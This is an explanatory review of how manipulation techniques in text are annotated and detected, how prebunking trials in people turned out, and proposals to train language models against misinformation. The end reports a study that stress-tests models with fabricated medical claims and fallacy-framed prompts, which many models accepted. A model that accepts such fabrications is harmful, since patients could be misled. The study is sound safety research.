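> He stopped speaking a week after the injection, so the injection did it. Heartless bureaucrats buried the truth. Speak up now, or your child is next.

An annotator could mark five spans in it, two of which overlap.

| Span | Technique |
|---|---|
| The whole first sentence | Causal oversimplification |
| "Heartless bureaucrats" | Name-calling |
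| "buried the truth" | Loaded language |
| The whole last sentence | False dilemma |
| "your child is next" | Appeal to fear |

A second annotator might label "Heartless" as loaded language, or leave "buried the truth" unmarked as a plain accusation. Neither choice would be unreasonable.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model marked is right) with recall (how much of what the annotators marked the model found). If S is the set of the model's spans and T the set of the annotators' spans, then

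P = (1/|S|) · Σ |s ∩ t| / |s|

R = (1/|T|) · Σ |s ∩ t| / |t|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The sums run over pairs of spans with the same label, and |s ∩ t| is the number of characters they share. For example, a model might mark "bureaucrats" as name-calling, "buried the truth" as loaded language, and "your child is next" also as loaded language. The first span lies inside the annotator's, so it adds 1 to the precision sum. It covers 11 of the annotator's 21 characters, so it adds 0.52 to the recall sum. The second span adds 1 to both sums. The third has the wrong label and adds nothing. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 1.52/5, and F1 is 0.42.

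In easier versions of the task, the model only has to say whether a sentence is manipulative or list its techniques, and F1 counts whole sentences or labels instead of characters. F1 also depends on how common manipulation is in the test set. A detector that flags 80% of manipulative sentences and 20% of honest ones has an F1 of 0.80 if half the sentences are manipulative but 0.29 if 5% are, even though its ability to tell the two apart (d′) is the same. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

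### How far people agree

Da San Martino and colleagues had two pairs of annotators work through the articles, each person alone at first. They measured agreement with γ, which accounts for both the position and the label of each marked span. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For position alone, γ was 0.30 in one pair and 0.34 in the other. When the labels also had to match, it was 0.24 and 0.28. The small difference suggests that annotators seldom disagreed about a span's label. More often, one marked a span that the other did not.

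Each pair then met a third expert to settle the doubtful cases. Agreement between each annotator and the final version, labels included, ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. Because the final version was built from the same annotators' marks, these figures show that people can reach a settlement after discussion, but not whether a new pair would reach the same one. In the discussions, they kept 5,921 of the 11,122 spans that only one person had marked. The finished corpus has 7,485 spans, so most of them seem to be ones that one trained annotator in the pair had missed.

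Inconsistent annotation limits what a model can learn, because similar phrases are marked in one article and unmarked in another. It also limits what a test can show. A model loses points for finding a real appeal to fear that the annotators overlooked, and a very high score may mean that the model has learned one annotation team's habits.

The study by Jose and colleagues offers a rare chance to separate the annotators' limits from the detectors'. They used the corpus to train one detector for each of six common techniques, then had people count the same techniques in 200 articles written by Llama 3.1. The table compares agreement between two people with agreement between the detector and a person, using κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

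| Technique | Detector's F1 on the corpus | κ, two people | κ, detector and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name-calling | 0.84 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

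For loaded language, the detector agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, so these labels could hardly show that another detector was better. For appeals to fear, people agree well with one another but the detector agrees with them much less, and that gap is due to the detector. The detector's F1 on the corpus is highest for flag-waving, but it detects flag-waving poorly in Llama's articles, which suggests that a good score on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

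### Scores from 2020 to 2026

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition with two tasks. In one, teams had to find the spans. In the other, the organisers supplied the spans and teams had to name the technique, choosing from the 14 labels left after the organisers had merged or dropped the rarest. The best F1 for naming was 0.62, which here means that the winning system named 62% of the spans correctly. Doing both tasks at once is much harder, and the best model in the 2019 paper scored 0.23 on the combined task.

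Part of the later progress came from making the task easier. Jose and colleagues' average F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when they asked only whether a sentence contained a given technique, instead of asking for the exact phrases.

*Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to detect manipulation in Ukrainian and Russian Telegram posts. The winning team's F1 was 0.49 for naming ten techniques and 0.64 for finding manipulative spans of any kind. Akhynko and colleagues' entry, which came second at naming techniques, scored 0.78 on loaded language but 0.29 on straw men and 0.22 on bandwagon appeals, both of which had far fewer examples.

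Kmainasi and colleagues compared large general models with much smaller ones they had fine-tuned on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received definitions of the techniques but no examples.

| System | English: manipulative or not | English: which techniques | English: span and technique | Arabic: which techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
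| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.73 | 0.39 | not applicable | 0.58 |

In Arabic, both large models named techniques less accurately than a program that always answers "loaded language". The models had to give every kind of answer to a single prompt, which may have lowered their accuracy, and both now have successors that could do better.

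GPT-5 may score low because it judges manipulation by a different standard from the annotators', which a fine-tuned model can learn, rather than because it cannot recognise manipulation. One of Kmainasi and colleagues' results suggests this. When they trained a model on their enlarged English collection to classify sentences only as manipulative or not, its F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.71 on the new test but fell from 0.64 to 0.59 on an older English one. Training on several kinds of label at once, in both languages, avoided this fall. Training in English alone also cut the Arabic score for naming techniques from 0.24 to 0.05.

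Models succeed mostly on common techniques. On the English test, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.44 for loaded language, 0.12 for appeals to fear and zero for causal oversimplification. It also scored zero on ten of the 11 techniques with fewer than 20 examples each. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports a similar spread, with scores of 0.68 for loaded language in Polish and zero for guilt by association in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian.

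In the vaccine post, a detector with this profile would probably catch "buried the truth" but miss the step from "a week after the injection" to "the injection did it", which is what a parent most needs explained. A large general model may well explain that step when a user asks about it directly, but these tests do not measure such answers.

The scores for written explanations are even less informative. Kmainasi and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write reference explanations from the correct labels, then measured how closely other models' explanations resembled them. On the English texts, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.72, but explanations picked at random from other texts scored 0.63. As they acknowledge, resemblance does not show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could presumably write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong label.

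### Grouping techniques by intent

"Loaded language" says little about what a post is for. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, tried to capture that with 17 new labels in five groups, each named after a goal:

- distort reality and rewrite the past
- shift blame and justify aggression
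- delegitimise the opponent
- manufacture consent and identity
- confuse and distract

The labels were applied to tweets about Russia's war on Ukraine. These categories are attractive for a model that explains manipulation, because "this post blames the victim for the attack" is more useful to a reader than "this post uses emotive words".

People found the new labels much harder to agree on. Here κ was 0.31, compared with 0.59 for an older list of techniques applied to tweets from the same source. κ is defined as

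κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two people agree and p_e the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 10% of tweets, these values correspond to agreement on about 38% and 63%.

One tweet was a sarcastic question about whether Nazis become acceptable when they kill Russians instead of Jews. Of seven raters, three thought it delegitimised the opponent, two that it shifted blame and two that it distorted reality. The most common answer was counted as correct, although four of the seven raters had chosen a different one.

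Fine-tuning on only 210 tweets raised the F1 of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, from 0.48 to 0.69 on the five groups plus a category for honest tweets. The best result on the older scheme was 0.66. These averages give common categories more weight, and half of the 200 test tweets were not propaganda, so the weaker results on the rarer goals have less effect on the scores. When every category counts equally, the scores are 0.54 on the five groups plus honest tweets and 0.56 on the older scheme.

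Intent labels also go beyond the text. Saying that a post aims to distort reality accuses its author, unlike saying that a sentence appeals to fear. The mother who wrote about her son may believe every word, and an explainer trained on intent labels could accuse her of a distortion she never intended.

### Sentences that only look manipulative

Jose and colleagues reviewed what their detectors had flagged and found mistakes with a common cause. The detectors react to words regardless of how they are used in the sentence.

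| Technique flagged | What the sentence did |
|---|---|
| Name-calling | Reported that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless" |
| Appeal to fear | Reported that people were wondering when a major earthquake would hit the west coast |
| Flag-waving | Offered prayers for "our state" after an earthquake |
| Loaded language | Described sugar prices as "languishing" |

The doubt detector mainly flagged questions. Each detector read one sentence at a time, so it could not use the rest of the article to tell a report from an attack.

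The goalkeeper error would be especially damaging in an explainer. A fact-check of the vaccine post has to quote "Heartless bureaucrats", and a detector that cannot distinguish a quotation from an assertion will find name-calling in the fact-check too. With the earthquake error, the detector would label a doctor's warning about measles as fearmongering.

Reading more context should help, but larger models have made similar mistakes. Before fine-tuning, all four models that Stähelin and colleagues tested tended to label a tweet as propaganda if it mentioned the war alongside words such as "Nazi", even when the tweet was reporting events or criticising propaganda. Fine-tuning greatly reduced this, and most of the remaining errors were on heated tweets of the kind that people also disagree about.

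Reliance on such words weakens the main hope that technique training will carry over to narratives the model has never seen. The Telegram competition hardly tested this because, as Akhynko and colleagues point out, its organisers apparently split the posts without regard to date. A detector could therefore do well by recognising familiar stories. A harder test would exclude every post about one narrative, such as the one linking vaccines to autism, from the training data and then test the detector on those posts.

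### A technique does not settle whether a claim is true

Da San Martino and colleagues chose techniques that an annotator can recognise without looking anything up. They left out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because spotting it means comparing sources. This makes the labelling practical, but the labels don't indicate whether the claims are true.

Accurate messages can therefore fit the definitions of these techniques. In one of their own examples from 2020, the organisers label the headline "WHO: Coronavirus emergency is 'Public Enemy Number 1'" as name-calling. The phrase fits the definition, but the emergency was real. The organisers define an appeal to authority as a claim that rests on an expert's support with no other evidence. A short, correct answer to the parent, such as "the WHO says that vaccines do not cause autism", meets that definition.

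Knowing that a post uses fear doesn't tell a reader whether its claims about vaccines are true. Rejecting a claim because someone argued for it badly is itself a mistake in reasoning, and an explainer that only names the technique encourages that mistake. A good answer also has to say what the 31 studies found, which no technique detector can supply. Akhynko and colleagues state that their system looks for manipulation whether or not the facts support the claim.

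### Who decides what is manipulative

Researchers can check labels on vaccine arguments against the evidence, but they can't do this for many political and philosophical disputes. People who disagree about abortion or the moral status of animals often disagree about which arguments are fair. One side may see a vivid description of suffering as relevant evidence, while the other sees it as an appeal to emotion. Nobody can put together a neutral set of labelled examples for such disputes. Training on other subjects may not solve this problem, because philosophy may have its own ways of misleading people. On this view, a model trained to explain manipulation spreads its labellers' judgement to everyone who uses it.

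The existing schemes lend some support to the objection. Stähelin and colleagues list criticism of NATO, the EU and the UN under "anti-establishment framing", and count a cool, analytical justification of aggression as another technique. These categories may suit tweets about Russia's invasion, but a general assistant that used them could mark a pacifist's case against NATO as propaganda. The annotators were mostly early-career computer scientists from Germany and Ukraine, and the researchers want a broader group in future.

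The older corpus is also skewed. More than four fifths of its articles came from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic. About two thirds of those came from three sites, all on the American right, so a model could learn to associate manipulation with the subjects those sites cover most. Da San Martino and colleagues used professional annotators because, in early trials, ordinary annotators rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs, but professionals' beliefs could also affect their labels.

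Researchers can rely less on labellers if they define manipulation by its effects. If a way of arguing persuades people of falsehoods as readily as of truths, its persuasiveness is weak evidence for the conclusion. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers, then warn readers about the same technique in disputes where the answer is unknown, without telling them what to conclude. It is uncertain whether the findings transfer to such disputes, since good reasoning in philosophy may differ in kind from good reasoning about facts.

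Defenders of explaining can also reply that suppression requires the same judgement, because someone has to decide which criticisms of NATO go into the filter or the forget set. A user of a model trained to explain sees the sentence, the label and the reason, and can object that the label is unfair. If the developer has filtered the criticism out, the user gets a less complete answer and cannot tell why.

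The reply is sound when both methods target the same material, but often they don't. To suppress the vaccine narrative, a developer has to settle one factual question, and the evidence on it is strong. Technique labels, however, apply to every speech and editorial, including those about questions that no evidence could settle. The explainer is also only partly open, because users see the labels it applies but not those it leaves out, and they may assume that an unmarked post is honest.

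How the model presents its labels can reduce the harm. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that detectors could be used to suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommend using them to assist trained reviewers. An assistant talking to the public has no such reviewer, but it could still quote the words it is labelling, give the definition it is applying, and say when people disagree. For the tweet about Nazis, an honest explanation would include the fact that seven raters read it in three different ways.

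## What trials show about teaching people to spot manipulation

Naming the manipulation technique in a post is useful only if readers then judge the post better. Psychologists have studied a similar question for more than sixty years by teaching people how manipulation works and then testing whether it still works on them. In quizzes, people are usually good at identifying a technique they have just learned about. The training helps less, and sometimes not at all, when they have to decide whether a claim is true or whether to share it.

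### From cultural truisms to 19-second videos

William McGuire, an American psychologist, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. His experiments with college students used "cultural truisms", beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth. People who have never heard a belief attacked have no practice in defending it, so even a weak attack may shake them. To prepare them, McGuire showed them a mild attack in advance and refuted it. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025), Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues trace today's methods to a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis, in which this approach protected beliefs particularly well.

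Inoculation has three steps. First, a warning that someone may try to mislead them gives people a reason to resist. Next, an example too weak to persuade them shows what the attempt looks like. Finally, a refutation gives them a reply in advance. This can all be done quickly. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues made a 19-second video that warned viewers about emotional manipulation and illustrated fearmongering with an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

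An inoculation can target either a narrative or a technique. To protect parents against the vaccine narrative, a health service could warn them that they may see a post about a child who stopped speaking after an injection, and explain why the timing is misleading. This gives parents the relevant facts, but only for one story, which someone has to anticipate. The yoga video never mentions vaccines. Its makers hope viewers will recognise the same kind of fear in any post, even one on a topic nobody foresaw. But a viewer who does so will not have learned about the 31 studies from the video.

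Some inoculations fall between the two. Biddlestone and colleagues describe one from 2017 that warned people about false balance, which means giving a few contrarians the same weight as a scientific consensus. The warning made people less susceptible to misinformation about climate change.

Manipulation techniques can do more damage than outright falsehoods. Biddlestone and colleagues give the example of a 2021 newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline implied a cause from timing alone, as the post about the boy does. They cite research that combined experiments with data on what people saw on social media and estimated that such misleading headlines did 46 times as much damage to people's willingness to be vaccinated as falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers.

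The best-known technique-based inoculation is a browser game called Bad News, which over a million people have played. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how the player poses as someone who spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, inventing conspiracy theories and trolling. Practising these techniques may help players remember what they learn, but the game only reaches people who choose to play it, whereas an advertisement can also reach people who wouldn't.

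### Recognising a technique in a quiz

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five videos of about a minute and a half, each on one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. In online experiments, viewers became better at telling invented posts that used the technique from neutral ones.

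The researchers then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube to Americans who watched political news. Within 24 hours, some of these viewers and some people in a control group answered a one-question quiz about the technique used in an invented post. The share who recognized the technique was about 5 to 10% higher among those who had seen a video. The gain was small, but Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

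The Instagram study reported a much larger effect. Its campaign targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days after showing the yoga video, the researchers ran a poll in users' feeds with one invented headline and two possible answers. Of the 403 respondents who had seen the video, 59.6% correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the 403 respondents in the control group. The difference was 21 percentage points, with a margin of about seven either way. Reaching people was also cheap, at $8.25 per thousand views.

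However, random guessing would produce 50% correct answers, so the control group did worse than chance and the treated group only somewhat better. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Instagram's advertising tools do not allow fully random assignment and only users who had watched at least half of the video could enter the treated group. The campaign collected 403 answers from each group, out of 45,285 treated users and 188,137 control users. Treated users were therefore about four times as likely to answer, though fewer than 1% of either group did. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems but describe the self-selection into the poll as symmetrical, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in response rates. People who watch an advertisement about manipulation and then answer a question about it are probably more interested in the subject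 than people who scroll past both.

The poll also contained no honest headlines, so it cannot show whether users became better judges or just more suspicious. If the video had also raised the share of honest headlines that users called manipulative from 20% to 38%, their ability to tell the two kinds apart, measured by d′, would have stayed the same. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that emotional content is not always fallacious, but reply that a communicator can make the same point without exploiting emotion.

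Biddlestone and colleagues did include honest posts when they tested six videos they had made on 3,186 people. Each person watched one of the videos or an educational film about freezer burn, then rated how manipulative various posts were. All six videos made people rate posts that used the relevant technique as more manipulative, but only two, on polarising language and straw men, clearly widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and honest posts. The video on moving the goalposts, which means demanding new evidence whenever someone meets the old demand, seemed to make people distrust honest posts too. The other three, on conspiracy theories, fake experts and whataboutism, hardly affected ratings of honest posts but did not widen the gap by enough to rule out chance.

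### Better judgement or more suspicion

In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed studies of inoculation games and found that the games made players more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This finding made response bias a central issue. Researchers have since disagreed, in part, about how to choose the headlines and score the answers.

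Most trials ask people to rate how reliable each headline is, often from 1 to 7, and then compare average ratings. In the first large evaluation of the game Bad News, about 14,000 players seemed to become better at telling true headlines from fake ones. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that its headlines made a fair test impossible. The researchers had invented the fake headlines, but the true ones had been so widely covered in the news that players rated them near the top of the scale before the game began. If a player became suspicious of everything, their rating of an unfamiliar fake headline might fall from 3.5 to 2.9, while their rating of a famous true one would hardly change. The gap between the two ratings would widen even though the player was no better at judging unfamiliar news.

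Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis instead of average ratings. This method treats each point on the rating scale in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "false", and plots the share of true headlines a person accepts against the share of fake ones. The further the curve bows away from the diagonal, the better the person distinguishes true headlines from fake ones, regardless of how readily they accept headlines in general. Unlike d′, the method does not require two bell curves of equal width. It still needs comparable headlines, because no analysis can show whether people have improved at recognising truths they already knew.

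One trial stood out in favour of Bad News even under this analysis. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in India and found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone judged one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve, and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one, though the sample was too small to detect a very small benefit. Players also did not become measurably more suspicious, so this result does not support the claim that the game increases distrust.

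Other researchers have independently found the shift towards suspicion. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham and colleagues tested Canadian undergraduates and found that players rated posts as less believable overall, while their ability to tell true posts from false ones changed little, if at all. They add that players may only have used the rating scale differently, without finding the posts less believable. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues that also found more scepticism and no improvement in telling true from false.

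Inoculation's supporters answered with a large reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing bias. But in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025), Sun, Bai and colleagues reported that prebunking made people stricter without making them better at telling true from false.

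| | Simchon and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 33, from one extended research group | 30, from a search of the wider literature |
| Participants | 37,025 | 30,530, of whom 19,260 are in the main analysis |
| Interventions | Inoculation games and videos | Seven kinds, with media literacy the largest |
| Discrimination after inoculation | Better | No clear change |
| Response bias after inoculation | No clear change | Stricter |

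The two analyses differ most in which measures they pool. Sun and colleagues use "prebunking" for a wide range of measures, including media literacy lessons, reminders to think about accuracy, payments for correct answers, and an exercise in which people write to an older relative. According to their supplementary tables, the main analysis includes 5,015 people who received media literacy training and only 729 who received an inoculation, so their conclusion about prebunking in general is weak evidence about inoculation. The figure of 30,530 comes from an extended analysis that adds tests before the training and weeks after it, so it probably counts some people more than once.

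The separate estimate for inoculation is a change in d′ of 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.14, which is compatible with a small decline, no effect or a small improvement. The estimated shift towards strictness is 0.10, with a range from 0.01 to 0.21, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. Inoculation improved d′ by about 0.2 less among people over 30 than among those aged 18 to 29. This difference rests on few people, but it is a reason not to assume the Instagram result would hold for older users.

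The statistical models also differ. Simchon and colleagues fitted one hierarchical Bayesian model, which jointly estimates the effect in each experiment and the average across experiments. Sun and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which compares several interventions through the control groups they share. Both methods are reasonable, and how each team prepared the data may matter more than which method it chose.

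To calculate d′, Sun and colleagues had to turn each rating into a yes or no. On scales with a middle option, such as 1 to 7, they treated the middle answer as missing and excluded participants with missing answers. They lost 28% of participants overall, perhaps including many of the least certain ones. They repeated the analysis on a smaller dataset in which no scale had a middle option, but none of the participants in it had received an inoculation. The second analysis therefore doesn't test whether the exclusions distorted the inoculation result.

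Simchon and colleagues' evidence has a different weakness, which is that it comes only from their own group's experiments. Stafford points this out, though he praises their open data and preregistration. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake posts with obvious and unrealistic warning signs, adding more of them does not remove it, and 33 similar studies should count for much less than 33 independent ones.

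Differences in test material may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who has just learned about emotional language should be better at telling an invented post full of it from a neutral one. The same lesson may not help with two real headlines, one true and one false, that are equally emotional. If so, inoculation could improve discrimination on their group's tests, as Simchon and colleagues say, yet do little to help people tell true news from false, as their critics say.

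How much extra suspicion matters depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, and in 203 they made more errors on true news than on false, usually by a small margin. So most people already lean slightly towards disbelief. They also encounter far more true news than false, so a training course that made them more sceptical of all news could easily do more harm than good.

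Sun and colleagues also found that paying participants for correct answers, without giving them any lesson, raised d′ by 0.20. This was the clearest improvement among the seven interventions, and it did not make participants stricter. Some mistakes must therefore come from a lack of effort or attention, which teaching people about manipulation does not necessarily change.

### Judging whether a claim is true

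To separate emotional manipulation from falsehood, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) used headlines based on real true and false claims and varied whether each contained emotionally manipulative language. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Neither did a reminder to consider accuracy on its own. Combining the video and the reminder did make people better at this, mainly because they believed more of the true claims.

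This fits the fact that emotional headlines can be true. The reminder may help by making clear that emotion is one clue and accuracy is the goal. The result also supports having a model both name the technique and assess the claim.

A broader review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and found more favourable results. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

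| Outcome | Number of studies | Effect of inoculation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in misinformation | 31 | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.23 |
| Belief in true information | 26 | +0.20 | +0.06 to +0.33 |
| Gap between the two | 12 | +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.28 |

General suspicion does not easily explain the rise in belief in true information. The rise may partly reflect the type of inoculation, since it was larger in studies about climate change, and messages about specific content did better than those about techniques. A message that refutes a climate myth often states the correct fact, so people may be learning that fact. However, Lu and colleagues measured discernment as a difference between ratings, which suspicion can widen if the true items are already familiar. Seabrooke and colleagues identified this problem in the first evaluation of Bad News.

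The health results, which are the most relevant to the vaccine narrative, are weaker. Across nine studies, inoculation reduced belief in health misinformation by 0.28 and had no clear effect on belief in true health information. Only two of the health studies reported discernment, and their average gain was 0.06, which chance could explain. A health service could reasonably expect inoculation to make parents believe fewer false posts, but not to make them better at telling reliable advice from unreliable.

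Inoculation may also fail against large amounts of real disinformation. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues assigned 6,816 people to conditions that included six inoculations. One stressed the scientific consensus on climate change, another the trustworthiness of climate scientists, and a third the pros and cons of climate action. The others appealed to moral values, accuracy or positive emotions. Participants then read 20 real posts by opponents of climate action.

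The posts weakened people's belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, their feelings about climate action by 0.33, their ability to detect disinformation by 0.14 and their environmentally friendly behaviour in a task by 0.24. The inoculations gave almost no protection, although five of the six had increased people's motivation to resist persuasion.

Spampatti and colleagues set a harder test than most, using one short text to protect people against 20 posts. The texts also reminded people of general points, such as the agreement among 97 to 99% of climate scientists, instead of refuting each post, whereas McGuire's method depended on refuting the attack. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a general reminder, though they do little to show that a specific refutation would fail.

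### From a quiz to a feed

People often learn a skill in one setting and fail to use it in another, which psychologists call the transfer problem. This could happen with spotting manipulation, because people are told to look for it in a quiz but not in a social media feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, using the emotional-language video from the 2022 YouTube study.

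The researchers used Yourfeed, a research website that imitates a social media feed. Participants scrolled through the first part of the feed, watched either the inoculation video or an unrelated one, and then continued scrolling. The researchers recorded what participants liked and shared and how long they looked at each post, without asking them to identify manipulation. In a preliminary study without videos, people shared negative posts more and liked positive posts more, much as they do on real platforms.

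| Participants | Posts in the feed | Effect of the video on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 953 | 120 real posts | None found |
| 962 | 80 real posts | None found |
| 951 | 80 invented posts using five techniques, with neutral ones | None found |
| 966 | 54 invented posts, either emotionally manipulative or neutral | Less sharing |

The video reduced sharing only in the last feed, where it cut the odds that people would share a manipulative post, relative to a neutral one, by about 20%. They still liked such posts as often as before. The effects on viewing time were inconsistent.

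The video may have taught people more than the results with real posts suggest, because Wang and colleagues measured how emotional these posts were, not whether they were manipulative. Someone who had understood the video might still share a friend's joyful news or a justified expression of anger. The result from the feed with five techniques is harder to explain this way, because its emotional posts came from the same set of invented examples that earlier researchers had used to show that the video works. The video no longer made a measurable difference once personal attacks, scapegoating and other tricks surrounded those posts. A feed with only one kind of manipulation may remind people of the lesson each time they see another example.

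Real platforms are more distracting than Yourfeed, where participants knew they were in a study and could not skip the video. Wang and colleagues therefore think their test gave the video a better chance of working than a real platform would. However, they did not test longer training or games, and a single short video could still have a benefit too small to detect with a thousand participants. Even a benefit that small might be worthwhile if millions of people saw the video.

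Surveys that ask people what they would share give more optimistic results. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that inoculation reduced willingness to share misinformation by 0.23 standard deviations in the short term. Lu and colleagues found an average of −0.35, with an uncertainty range from −0.79 to +0.09. One unusual study caused much of that uncertainty, and without it the average was −0.12 and clearly different from zero. They also found that the gap between willingness to share true and false information grew by 0.18. These figures measure intentions, which people report after a researcher has drawn their attention to the content. Wang and colleagues did not prompt their participants in this way, and the participants' behaviour barely changed.

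Transfer is less of an obstacle for a model that explains a post on request, because the user has already picked out the post and is paying attention to it. Posts that a user never thinks to question are harder, since even after a model has explained a hundred suspicious posts, its user may be no quicker to notice the next one.

### How long the training lasts

Most studies do not show whether the effect lasts. In Lu and colleagues' review, 35 of the 42 studies tested people immediately after the inoculation. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that the effects often wear off, and cite research that found memory to be a leading predictor of how fast they do. In that research, the effects of a short lesson about one technique lasted longer than those of a complex lesson about several.

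Their Instagram study is consistent with this. Five months after the campaign, 66.4% of treated users who answered a second poll were correct, compared with 44.0% in the control group, a gap of 22 points that was almost the same as before. But only 244 treated users answered, compared with 432 in the control group. The study did not track individuals over time, and most respondents were probably not the people who had answered the first poll. Both groups also scored about six points higher than in the first poll. Since the control group had seen no video, the later poll may have attracted more attentive people. The result still suggests that some viewers remember a simple message for months.

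*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, reports three experiments, with 151, 194 and 170 participants, in which people played either Bad News or Tetris. When the researchers tested Bad News players regularly, the players still rated fake news as less reliable three months later. Without regular tests, the effect faded within two months. The tests may have prolonged the effect by making people recall what they had learned.

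The effect that lasted three months in these players may have been mostly distrust. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise ROC analyses of two of the experiments, which compare people's judgements just before and just after the game. In both, players became much more suspicious, by 1.40 and 0.87 standard deviations, but their discrimination did not clearly improve.

Sun and colleagues mention in their summary that discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but their detailed estimates show that the control groups improved too. At four weeks, inoculated people had lost about 0.22 in d′ relative to the control group. Practice with the tests, or less attentive participants dropping out, could explain the general improvement better than a delayed benefit from training.

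The trials establish that a short lesson helps people recognise a manipulation technique soon afterwards, when someone asks them to look for it, and that inoculation usually makes people believe less misinformation at first. Researchers still dispute whether people become better at telling true from false, and the most convincing gains come when the lesson also directs attention to accuracy. There is good evidence that people intend to share less misinformation after a lesson, but not that they actually share less when nobody prompts them. Anyone who teaches people to spot manipulation should plan to repeat the lesson if the effects are to last, and should check each time that learners still believe honest sources.

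## Fine-tuning models on labelled falsehoods

Some of the psychologists who teach people to resist manipulation now recommend inoculating language models too. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the prebunking videos, and Yara Kyrychenko, both at the University of Cambridge, argued for this in a 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Raza and colleagues had already proposed a very different kind of training under the same metaphor. Their model immunisation uses labelled false claims to teach a model to correct them. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko would instead instruct the model to produce misinformation, fine-tune it on false health claims, and then remove the instruction.

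### False claims in hospital notes

The comment accompanies a study by Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues, who tested how often language models accept fabricated medical claims. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a trade report on the study, describes three kinds of test material: 140 health rumours from public forums, real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each, and realistic cases that the researchers wrote and physicians checked. The researchers asked each model to identify incorrect or fabricated information, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts built around ten logical fallacies, such as an appeal to popularity.

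Most accounts report 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a release from the researchers' own institution, reports nine models and over a million prompts. With the neutral prompt, the models accepted nearly a third of the fabrications. They accepted almost half of those in discharge notes but far fewer of those in social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributed the difference to the apparent authority of the source. One fabricated note recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

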